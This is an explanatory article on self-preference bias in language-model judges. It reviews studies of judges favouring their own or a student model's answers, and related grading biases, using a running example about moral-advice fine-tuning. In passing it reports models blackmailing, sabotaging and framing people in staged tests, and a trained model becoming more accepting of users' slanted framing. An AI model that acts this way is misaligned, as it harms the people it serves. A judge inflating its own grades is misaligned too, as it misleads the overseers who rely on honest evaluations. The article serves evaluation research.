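# Self-preference bias when a language model grades its own fine-tuned student

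## The generator, the student and the judge

Self-preference bias is a large language model's tendency to choose its own answers or give them higher scores, regardless of quality. Researchers have mostly measured it when a model grades text it wrote. A less obvious case is when the model grades a second model that learned from its text.

Suppose a developer wants a small model that gives good moral advice. She has a large language model write 30,000 worked answers to moral dilemmas, such as a nurse discovering a friend's dosing error or a son wondering whether to tell his father a diagnosis. Each answer sets out the considerations, weighs them and reaches a verdict. She then trains a base model on these answers. A base model has learned to continue text from a large corpus but has had no further training as an assistant. Finally, she collects answers to 300 new dilemmas from all three models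 and asks the large model whether the newly trained model reasons better than the base model, and whether it reasons better than the large model itself. The large model is the generator when it writes the training data and the judge when it grades the answers. The newly trained model is its student.

The case is invented, but its first half closely resembles work published by Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) built a set of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethically ambiguous situation. Anthropic's model Claude drafted and revised the scenarios, and the team sampled a first response to each. Claude then reread each response alongside the relevant part of its "constitution", the document that describes how Anthropic wants it to behave, and rewrote the response. Fine-tuning a Claude model on about 3 million tokens (word fragments)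 of this material reduced how often it misbehaved in staged tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime from 22% to about 1%. When the final rewriting step was left out, the rate was 19%. So a model's own moral writing can be effective training data. But these tests measure behavior in staged scenarios, and the developer in the running case wants to know whether her student *reasons* better.

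### Training on the generator's answers

The training method is supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs a dilemma $x$ with the generator's answer $y$, and training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to make that answer more probable, token by token. In symbols, it lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the next token of the generator's answer and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss falls whenever the student's predictions move toward the generator's text. It has no term for whether a verdict is right, and a habitual turn of phrase counts in it just as a moral premise does. A falling loss therefore means closer imitation. Whether imitation brings better moral reasoning depends on how good the generator's answers were and on what the student picks up from them.

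The figure of 30,000 comes from *Preference Leakage* (2025), in which Li, Sun and colleagues drew that many prompts from a general collection of instructions and had three generators (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) answer all of them. They fine-tuned two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, which gave six students. They avoided the ready-made assistant versions because those might already have learned from some other model's output. Their prompts were not moral dilemmas. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) is closer in subject, since its synthetic data are answers to open-ended questions about work, health and other personal decisions. Each round of training in that paper normally restarts from the same initial model, so anything passed from one round to the next comes through the written answers. In the running case, as long as the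 base model is unrelated to the generator, anything the student has of the generator likewise came through the 30,000 answers.

### What the judge receives and returns

A language-model judge is an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes prompts that show the usual pattern. For a pairwise comparison, the judge receives the user's question and two answers, labelled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The prompt instructs it to evaluate the answers impartially on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and not to let their order or length influence it. The judge returns a short explanation, then a verdict of A, B or a tie in a fixed format. The prompt does not name the model behind either answer. The verdicts on 300 dilemmas are combined into a win rate, for instance the share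 of dilemmas on which the student beat the base model.

In direct scoring, the judge sees one answer and returns a number, which ranges from 1 to 10 in Zheng and colleagues' prompt. This scales better than pairwise comparison, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. However, a single score can miss a small difference between two answers and may shift when the developer changes the judge.

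A rubric breaks the grade into criteria, each of which the judge marks as met or not met. For the nurse's dilemma, a criterion might be "mentions the patient's interest in knowing about the error". In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) use HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 48,562 criteria for 5,000 test cases. Every criterion has a weight that the judge does not see, and some are negative, so an answer loses points for meeting them. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference under all three forms of grading, even though rubrics look more objective than an overall impression.

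Pairwise comparison has its own defect, position bias, in which the judge may favour an answer because it comes first or second. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar GPT-3.5 answers, GPT-4's verdicts stayed consistent in only 65% of cases and an early Claude model's in 24%. That was a hard test and those models are now old, but newer models still have the problem. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. Where the human ratings differed most, the small model still reversed its verdict on 22.7% of pairs and the large one on 2.6%. Where the ratings nearly tied, the figures were 35.1% and 16.6%.

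The standard remedy is to run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Zheng and colleagues declare a winner only if the same answer wins both times and otherwise record a tie. Pombal and colleagues also count a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win, but record a tie if each answer wins once. The same verdicts can therefore produce different win rates, so a developer who reports a win rate should say which rule she used.

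Swapping the order of the answers doubles the number of calls and can also lower accuracy. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping raised one judge's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on the MT-Bench questions but lowered that of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 points on adversarial examples. Part of the loss may come from verdicts that become ties when the answer key has a winner. More importantly here, swapping does not correct self-preference, because a judge that favours its own style of writing can favour it in either position.

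### Why one model does both jobs

The most obvious reason to use a model as the judge is that it saves human labor. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, and collected about 3,000 votes on their 80 test questions. The developer has 300 dilemmas, with three pairs to compare on each (student and base model, student and generator, base model and generator). Judging every pair in both orders takes 1,800 judgments. She will want them again for every new version of the student, and a program can run them unattended.

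She also has no answer key. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but nothing comparable exists for the nurse's dilemma. Pombal and colleagues note that people turn to language-model judges because ground truth is usually missing. These judges seemed a good substitute when Zheng and colleagues compared them with people. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with their human experts in 85% of cases, and the experts agreed with one another in 81%. However, those were general questions, such as a request for a travel blog post, so the result is little evidence of how well a model would agree with experts on a question about a dying father.

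The judge doesn't have to be the same model as the generator, but the developer has a reason to use one model for both jobs. She chose her generator because she thought it was the strongest moral reasoner she could afford, and giving the grading to a weaker model would seem perverse. Li and colleagues found that using the same or related models for both jobs is widespread. Three well-known tests of chat models (AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench) used GPT-4 as judge while ranking models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, which had learned from the output of GPT-4 or its relatives. Li and colleagues also list six research papers that used the same or related models to write data and to evaluate. They call the resulting inflation of a student's grades preference leakage.

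A judge's grade can double while the student's measured knowledge hardly changes. In an early result on Vicuna from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the 7-billion-parameter base model LLaMA 2.74 points out of 10, and 5.95 after fine-tuning on only about 3,000 selected conversations. The same training raised the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 prefers. People liked that style too, so the higher grade doesn't prove that GPT-4 was biased.

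### What "reasons better morally" could mean

Suppose the judge picks the student's answer to the nurse's dilemma over the base model's. This could mean that the student reached a better *verdict*, saying the nurse should report the error when the base model advised silence. Someone has to supply the right verdict, and some researchers take it from a crowd. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a Reddit forum where users pass judgment on each other's conduct, and cautions that such a collection is demographically and culturally skewed. Others take it from tradition, as in MORABLES, a test that asks a model to pick the moral of a classical fable.

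The student's answer could also contain *more of the relevant considerations*. Both models might tell the nurse to report, but only the student might notice that the patient may still be in danger. Checking this requires someone to decide which considerations are relevant and to distinguish an answer that contains more of them from one that is just longer. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each list with rephrased copies of its own items. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude model rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. *Judging the Judges* finds that some recent judges still favor longer answers, while Claude slightly favors shorter ones.

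The student could also weigh the considerations more soundly, which is probably what most people have in mind and is the hardest to define. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), annotators from a pool of eight, all graduate students or above, rated the reasoning behind a moral precept from 1 (unconvincing) to 4 (convincing) and marked the deductive step as correct or incorrect. The standard can also come from an ethical theory instead of human judgment. *MoralReason* (2025) rewards a model both for its decision and for reasoning within a chosen framework, whether utilitarian, deontological (based on duties) or virtue-ethical. A high score means that the model reasons as, say, a utilitarian would, but it doesn't settle whether one ought to be a utilitarian.

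De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the small Gemma 4 model by reinforcement learning on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt and compared them in pairs, in both orders, and its own preferences supplied the reward. Before training, it agreed with human raters on 78.5% of the pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders. Training made its advice more decisive. On ambiguous dilemmas, the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But its accuracy on the fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's slanted framing of a problem in 7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%. The experiment covers only one small model, and reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning on a generator's answers. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a model which learns to write arguments it prefers will also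 become a better judge.

If the developer only asks her judge which answer reasons better morally, she has given it no standard. The judge has to rely on the moral views and tastes it got from training, and those same views and tastes shaped the 30,000 answers.

### The first naming of the bias

Researchers have suspected that language-model judges favour themselves since the first systematic studies of such judges. In June 2023 Zheng and colleagues, who popularised the term "LLM-as-a-judge", borrowed "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology to describe the possibility that a judge favours answers it generated. They found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human graders did, and the early Claude model gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the other two judges also favoured some models besides themselves. Because the data were limited and the differences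 small, Zheng and colleagues did not conclude whether the bias existed. They noted that a controlled test would be difficult because it would mean rephrasing one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality. Those models are now outdated, but the question remains. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges of answers about images also tend to give their own answers higher marks, though this alone does not establish bias, since the answers may have deserved those marks.

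The developer still has three questions to answer. Is the bias real, or do judges pick their own answers because those answers are better? Does it extend to answers the judge didn't write, if they come from a student trained on the judge's data? If so, can she remove the bias and still use the generator as her judge?

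## Telling bias from a deserved preference

Suppose the developer's judge picks its own answer over the student's on 70% of the dilemmas. She can't call that bias yet, because the judge is the larger model and may well have written the better answer on those dilemmas.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express the problem in a small model of a judge. The judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus a bonus, and the bonus is zero unless the judge wrote the answer itself. The probability that it picks its own answer is then

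$$P(\text{own answer wins}) = \sigma(\delta + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\delta$ is how much better the judge's answer really is, $b$ is the bonus, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. With $\delta = 0.85$ and $b = 0$, the judge wins 70% of the time and deserves to. With $\delta = 0$ and $b = 0.85$ it also wins 70% of the time, although the two answers are equally good. The win rate depends only on the sum, so collecting more dilemmas won't help. The developer needs a gold label for each dilemma, meaning an outside verdict on which answer is better. It can come from a checkable fact, from people, or from models unrelated to either contestant.

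### Gold labels from checkable answers

Gold labels are most reliable when answers can be checked against facts. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems with known solutions (MATH500), a multiple-choice knowledge test (MMLU), and short programming tasks whose solutions can be tested by running them (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, which ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o.

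Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues separated deserved votes from undeserved ones by keeping only the questions that either the judge or the other model, but not both, answered correctly. A judge shows legitimate self-preference when it picks its own answer and that answer is right, and harmful self-preference when it picks its own answer and that answer is wrong.

Qwen2.5 72B was the strongest judge in the set, and 96.57% of its votes for its own answers on the mathematics problems were deserved. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time on those problems and 73% of the time on MMLU.

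A strong judge can deserve most of its votes for itself and still usually prefer its own answer when it is wrong, because it is rarely the model that is wrong. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, exactly one of the two models is right. The judge is right on 95 and picks itself on 93 of them. It is wrong on the other 5 and picks itself on 4. Then 93 of its 97 votes for itself (96%) are deserved, but it still picks itself on 80% of the questions it got wrong.

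Among the eleven judges, those that solved more problems also graded more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the test. That supports the developer's instinct to have her strongest model do the grading. But on questions they got wrong, the stronger judges were more likely than the weaker ones to favor their own answer, most clearly on mathematics and MMLU.

### Gold labels from unrelated models

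No program can check an answer to an open-ended request like "help me write a toast for my sister's wedding", so Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues built their gold labels from the votes of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They tested judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and kept those families out of the panel so that no panel member would grade a model from its own family. They used 500 examples each from a set of open-ended requests (AlpacaEval), a German–English translation test and a test of truthfulness (TruthfulQA). They measured bias as the win rate the judge gives itself minus the win rate the panel gives it.

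One of their comparisons shows a preference that was fully deserved. Qwen2.5 72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B on the open-ended requests. The panel gave Qwen 54.5%, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Qwen looks slightly biased if its verdict is compared only with Llama's, because Llama gave Qwen 50.0% on the same answers.

Their results on model size seem to contradict those of Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues. Against the same Llama opponent, Qwen2.5 0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points and the 14B version by only 2.1, so larger models look less biased here. Part of the difference could come from the scale, since the same bonus $b$ has less effect on the win rate when one answer is far better than the other. In the formula above, a bonus of 0.85 adds 20 points between equal answers but less than 3 points when $\delta$ is 3. That,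 however, can't explain a figure as large as 41.7. The more important reason is that Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues average over all requests, nearly all of which a small model should lose, whereas harmful self-preference concerns only the requests that the judge should lose.

### Unearned credit and unrecognized merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a formula that connects the two kinds of result:

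$$\text{Bias} = (1-\text{Acc})\times\text{ILSP} \;-\; \text{Acc}\times(1-\text{LSP}).$$

- **Acc** is the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer deserves to win, according to the gold labels. It measures the judge as a writer, despite the name.
- **ILSP** (illegitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is the worse one. This is the rate of harmful self-preference.
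- **LSP** (legitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is the better one.

The judge votes for itself at a total rate of $\text{Acc}\times\text{LSP} + (1-\text{Acc})\times\text{ILSP}$. The bias is this rate minus Acc, the rate it deserves.

For example, a judge with Acc = 0.6, ILSP = 0.4 and LSP = 0.9 would have the better answer on 180 of the developer's 300 dilemmas and vote for itself on 162 of those. It would have the worse answer on the other 120 and vote for itself on 48 of those. In total, it would award itself 210 wins (70%) but deserve 180 (60%). The bias is $0.4\times0.4 - 0.6\times0.1 = 0.10$. Roytburg and colleagues call the first term unearned credit (here 48 dilemmas) and the second unrecognized merit (18 dilemmas).

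Because one term is subtracted from the other, a judge can have no net bias and still make many self-serving mistakes. With Acc = 0.6, ILSP = 0.3 and LSP = 0.8, both terms equal 0.12, so the judge's win rate is exactly right even though it gave itself 36 wins it didn't deserve and missed 36 it had earned. Qwen's modest 52.3% therefore doesn't rule out harmful self-preference on individual requests.

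A judge can also have a large bias without preferring its own answers. Suppose it votes at random, so that ILSP and LSP are both 0.5. The formula then reduces to 0.5 − Acc. If the judge's answers deserve to win 10% of the time, its bias is 40 percentage points. This is probably what happened with Qwen2.5 0.5B. Roytburg and colleagues reused the data from *Beyond the Surface* and found that this model voted for its own answer with an average probability of 49.8% when that answer was the worse one.

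### Substituting another model's wrong answer

Even a high ILSP is weak evidence of bias, because it comes from questions the judge answered badly. A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, so it might vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues designed a control to measure how often that happens.

Roytburg and colleagues start with a question on which the judge's answer lost to another model's reference answer, according to the gold label. They record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer, averaged over both orders of the two answers. Then they replace the judge's answer with a third model's answer to the same question that also lost to that reference, and ask the judge again. Neither answer is now the judge's own, so any support the losing answer still gets can't be self-preference. They repeat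 this with each model's answer if several other models lost, and average the results. Finally, they subtract the substitute's probability from the probability for the judge's own answer.

Suppose the judge votes for its own wrong answer with probability 0.50 and for the substitute with probability 0.45. Only 5 percentage points of the 50% depend on the answer being the judge's own, though a naive measurement would count all 50% as harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues average this difference over all the judge's losing cases and test whether the average is reliably above zero.

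They reran four earlier studies with the control, using 37,448 comparisons across 16 models and nine datasets. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when there was no "self" in the comparison. Only about half of the original findings remained statistically significant.

The table gives a selection of their results. The numbers are average probabilities in percent, and the substitute's column follows by subtraction.

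| Judge | Test | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for substitute | Surplus | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Code | 25.8 | 15.5 | 10.3 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 | 129 |
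| Llama 3.1 8B | Truthfulness | 37.6 | 28.5 | 9.1 | 559 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Truthfulness | 28.9 | 16.6 | 12.3 | 283 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5 | News summaries | 46.8 | 69.0 | −22.2 | 114 |

The drop averaged 98.8% on mathematics, where seven of the eleven judges ended at or below zero. It was smaller on translation (82.6%), open-ended requests (79.2%) and truthfulness (67.6%). Moral advice is more like these less checkable tasks than like mathematics, so the developer should not count on a near-total drop.

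The larger Qwen models kept a clear surplus on most tests. On the open-ended requests, the control largely reversed the ranking by size. Before the control, Qwen2.5 0.5B voted for its own worse answers slightly more often than the 1.5B version and about twice as often as the 14B and 32B versions. After the control, its surplus was −0.2 points, compared with 9.2 for the 14B version and 11.9 for the 32B version against the same opponent. This fits Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues' finding that stronger judges favor their own mistakes more.

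The 89.6% figure matches the unweighted average of the percentage drops for 50 combinations of judge and test, leaving out the news summaries. A combination with 20 cases therefore counts as much as one with more than 2,000, and a judge with a negative surplus contributes a drop of more than 100%, which offsets judges that remain biased. On MMLU the drops average about 93%, yet seven of the eleven judges still had a statistically significant surplus. The average is a good reason to distrust older measurements of self-preference, but the developer can't use it to determine whether her own judge is biased.

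### What the substitution leaves open

The substitute and the judge's answer both lost to the same reference, but one may still be worse than the other. Such a quality gap probably explains the large negative numbers on news summaries, which come from a rerun of the 2024 study that linked self-preference to self-recognition. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and may have been better than GPT-4's own. A surplus of −17.8 therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4 disfavors itself, and GPT-4 could still have a moderate bias toward its own summaries.

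Roytburg and colleagues checked whether judges and their substitutes were of similar ability. The judges' win rates correlated at 0.85 with those of the models that supplied their substitutes, and leaving out substitutes from the judge's own family made little difference. These checks make a general mismatch unlikely, but a judge and its substitute could still differ in ability on a particular test or question.

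A judge can also favor its own wrong answer because of the conclusion. If it got 42, it may prefer that answer to a substitute that gives 17 because it would get 42 again. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues limited the substitutes on the checkable tasks to those with the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning and wording differed. Averaged over the three tests, the surplus fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 for Qwen2.5 72B, stayed at about 12 for Qwen2.5 32B, and rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of these judges therefore favor something in their own text besides its conclusion, but the size of the effect depends heavily on which substitutes one accepts.

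The restriction is hard to apply to moral dilemmas, where two answers may reach the same verdict for different reasons. The control also misses shared errors. If the judge makes a moral mistake and votes just as readily for another model's answer with the same mistake, its surplus is zero even though its grade is wrong.

Roytburg and colleagues offer more evidence that most of a judge's bad votes come from uncertainty rather than a preference for its own work. They measured each judge's uncertainty on its losing cases by the entropy of its vote, which is highest at 50/50. Judges that were uncertain about their own answers were about equally uncertain about the substitutes (a correlation of 0.85). But a 70/30 vote for an answer has the same entropy as a 70/30 vote against it, so a judge could be equally uncertain about both and still lean toward its own wrong answers and away from the substitutes.

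They also retested an apparent remedy. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had reported that judges show less harmful self-preference when they reason step by step before giving a verdict. With the control in place, the effect was inconsistent. When the judge reasoned first, the surplus for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU fell from 23.3 points to 9.7, but on mathematics the surplus rose from 9.4 to 18.9 for Qwen2.5 7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5 14B. The number of cases differs between the two conditions, so the exact changes are uncertain, but the developer can't assume that step-by-step reasoning frees a judge of harmful self-preference.

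### Comparing answers that are equally hard to grade

Pombal and colleagues tested the same objection in a different way and found that most of the bias remained. They had judges read programs and predict whether each would pass a given test, then ran the tests to find the correct answers. For tests that the programs failed, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly predicted a pass for its own programs by its average rate for those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was about 20. It wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failures, or 38%, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models.

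Some evidence supports the objection that GPT-5 writes good code, so its rare bugs are subtle and anyone would miss them. Pombal and colleagues measured how hard each program was to grade by averaging the accuracy of all twelve judges on it. About 65% of GPT-5's failures were in programs that the judges graded with an average accuracy below 70%, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model at programming in the group.

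They therefore sorted the programs into bins by the judges' average accuracy and recalculated the ratio inside each bin. If subtle bugs were the whole explanation, every ratio should fall to about 1. GPT-5 had failures in five bins:

| Average accuracy of all judges | GPT-5's ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | 8.9 | 6.0–15.9 |
| 50–60% | 13.7 | 9.9–19.3 |
| 60–70% | 14.7 | 8.9–21.5 |
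| 70–80% | 7.4 | 1.5–15.6 |
| 80–90% | 0 | 0–0 |

GPT-5's ratio is below the original 20 but still large in four of the five bins. In the easiest bin, it didn't wrongly pass any of its roughly 70 failed programs, so its self-preference on code seems to depend on the programs being somewhat hard to judge. The sorting may slightly exaggerate this pattern, because GPT-5 is one of the twelve judges and each of its mistakes pushes a program toward a harder bin. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had ratios above 1, between 1.3 and 2.8, in the four bins from 50% to 90%, although the interval for the 80–90% bin included 1. In the 90–100% bin, Sonnet's ratio was about 93, but the interval ran from 30 to almost 7,000. Qwen3 235B showed no consistent self-preference even before the sorting.

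In a stricter comparison, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. This is close to the substitution control because the task is the same and both programs are wrong. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failure as Claude Sonnet's, 7.1 times as likely as GPT-oss-120B's and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen3 235B's. Each comparison rests on fewer than 250 tests and the intervals are wide, but all are well above 1. On medical advice, where a panel of models supplied the gold labels, the same comparison gave ratios of only 1.3 to 1.5.

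These checks rule out that GPT-5's programs are simply hard for every judge to grade, but the programs could still be especially hard for GPT-5. If it misread the task when writing a program, it may misread it the same way when grading and miss the error. Roytburg and colleagues address this possibility better by using only identical wrong answers, but they didn't test GPT-5 as a judge. Together, the two studies suggest that most of what people used to call self-preference was poor grading on hard questions, and that some strong judges also have a real bias.

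### When the gold labels come from models

If the developer follows Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues in taking the gold labels from a panel of unrelated models, every term in the decomposition depends on that panel.

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues compared their panel with human annotators on 100 open-ended requests, each answered by a large and a small Llama model. The panel gave the large model a win rate of 66% and the annotators gave it 63%, but the two agreed on only 74% of individual requests. Two graders with those win rates would agree about 54% of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, is about 0.43. Roytburg and colleagues report a kappa of 0.60 to 0.68 between the panel members themselves. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models share some tastes that people don't.

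Panel errors can make a perfect judge look biased. Suppose a judge always picks the better answer, and its own answer is better on 180 of the 300 dilemmas. If the panel is wrong on a random 26% of dilemmas, it will mark about 47 of the judge's 180 real wins as losses. It will also correctly mark about 89 of the 120 real losses, for a total of 136. The judge voted for itself on 47 of these, so its measured rate of harmful self-preference is 35%.

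The substitution control helps with this random error because the panel will also have marked some good substitutes as losers. If the substitutes are about as good as the judge's own answers, the errors cancel out. They don't cancel out if the panel is wrong in a consistent direction. For example, if the judge's answers are unusually good at addressing what a dying father would want to know, and the panel gives this little weight, the judge will vote for its own "losing" answers more often than for the substitutes. That surplus will look like bias even though it reflects better judgment. If the panel instead shares the judge's preference for, say, a soothing tone, it will mark undeserved wins as deserved, and the measurement will miss the bias.

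Roytburg and colleagues recommend human gold labels for future work on subjective tasks. If the developer can't afford them for every comparison, she should start with the dilemmas where the judge and the panel disagree, because both terms of the decomposition consist entirely of these cases. She should also get labels for a random sample of the dilemmas where they agree, because the judge and the panel may both be wrong.

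## Whether judges favour text because they recognise it

The grading prompt doesn't name the author of either answer, yet some strong judges favour their own. Researchers have two main explanations. The recognition hypothesis is that the judge can tell which answer it wrote and favours it for that reason. The familiarity hypothesis is that the judge favours any text it finds predictable, and its own text is usually the most predictable. The difference matters to the developer because her judge didn't write the student's answers.

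### The summarization experiment

The recognition hypothesis comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which come with human summaries, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize them. Each model then saw an article with two summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model. They measured recognition by asking, "Can you tell me which summary you wrote?" and preference by asking, in a separate prompt, which summary the model preferred. The model had to answer "1" or "2", and its score is the probability it gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the summaries, so 0.5 is chance.

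Without extra training, only GPT-4 was clearly above chance at recognition, scoring 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN. GPT-3.5 scored 0.54 and 0.48, and Llama 2 scored 0.51 on both. All three distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones. GPT-4 also had the strongest preference for its own summaries, at 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN.

Three models are too few to establish a relationship, so Panickssery and colleagues changed how well the models recognized their own writing. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from up to 500 articles, training them to answer the recognition question correctly. The training never mentioned quality. As controls, they fine-tuned other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. The table gives some of GPT-3.5's scores on CNN articles.

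| Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognition, 500 CNN articles | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Recognition, 500 XSUM articles | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Readability, CNN articles | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Length, CNN articles | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Vowel count, CNN articles | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always "1", CNN articles | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recognition and self-preference scores rise and fall together almost perfectly, and recognition training on one collection raised both scores on the other. The pattern is weaker for Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues say that both models passed 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples, but the recognition scores they list for Llama 2 after such training are all 0.80 or lower.

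### Why the fine-tuning doesn't prove causation

This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed recognition directly and preference changed with it. They also checked whether fine-tuning had simply made the models write better summaries, which would have justified the higher preference. Excluding some runs that ruined the model's writing, judges slightly preferred the original model's summaries to the fine-tuned model's, so fine-tuning had not improved them.

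However, the control runs allow another reading. GPT-3.5 trained to pick the longer summary gave its own CNN summary a probability of only 0.17 when asked which one it wrote. A model that is wrong that consistently isn't recognizing its own text. It was probably still picking the longer summary, and it seems to have done the same when asked which one it preferred. The two prompts share the same article, the same two summaries and the same "1" or "2" to answer, so a habit learned in fine-tuning for one question may carry over to the other. Panickssery and colleagues take the controls as evidence against confounders, since these models fall on the same line as the rest. But if the habit carries over after length training, it may also carry over after recognition training. In that case the line is weak evidence of why an *untrained* judge prefers its own text.

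"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" acknowledges that its experiments can't fully validate the claim that self-recognition causes self-preference. The study also had no gold labels for the summaries, and Roytburg and colleagues' rerun found no excess self-preference in GPT-4.

In a smaller experiment that tests causation more directly, Panickssery and colleagues labeled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary was 0.73 with the correct labels and 0.32 with the swapped ones, so it mostly preferred whichever summary was labeled as its own. On CNN, its preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and the labels had no effect on Llama 2 on either collection. Telling a judge who wrote a text can therefore change its preference, at least in one model on one kind of summary. But the developer's judge sees no labels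 and would have to infer the author from the text.

### Recognition when the judge's own answer is wrong

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) handles the lack of gold labels by using multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Five models, from Qwen2.5 7B to DeepSeek-V3, each chose an option and explained the choice. The models then judged pairs of answers in both orders, and Mahbub and Feng discarded verdicts that changed with the order. In a separate prompt, each judge said which of the two answers it had written.

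Recognition and preference correlated at r = 0.63 across more than 6,600 cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Preferring its own answer is never justified in these cases, so this correlation is more relevant to bias than the one on news summaries. However, it pools five judges of very different ability. Mahbub and Feng find that stronger models are both better at recognising their own answers and more likely to stick to their own mistakes, so part of the correlation may come from differences between judges, and the link within each judge may be weaker.

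Preference could also cause recognition. A judge asked which answer it wrote may pick the one it agrees with, reasoning in effect that it would have written the right answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Davidson and colleagues in which this seems to have happened. The models showed no consistent self-recognition and chose the answer they considered best, regardless of who had written it. Mahbub and Feng paraphrased the competing answers and came to the related view that shared belief drives both recognition and preference once differences of style are gone.

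### Newer tests of self-recognition

Recognition can explain why judges favour their own text only if they can identify that text. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, and found almost no sign that they can. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, a mix of stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all 1,000 texts of each length, one at a time, and answered whether it had written them.

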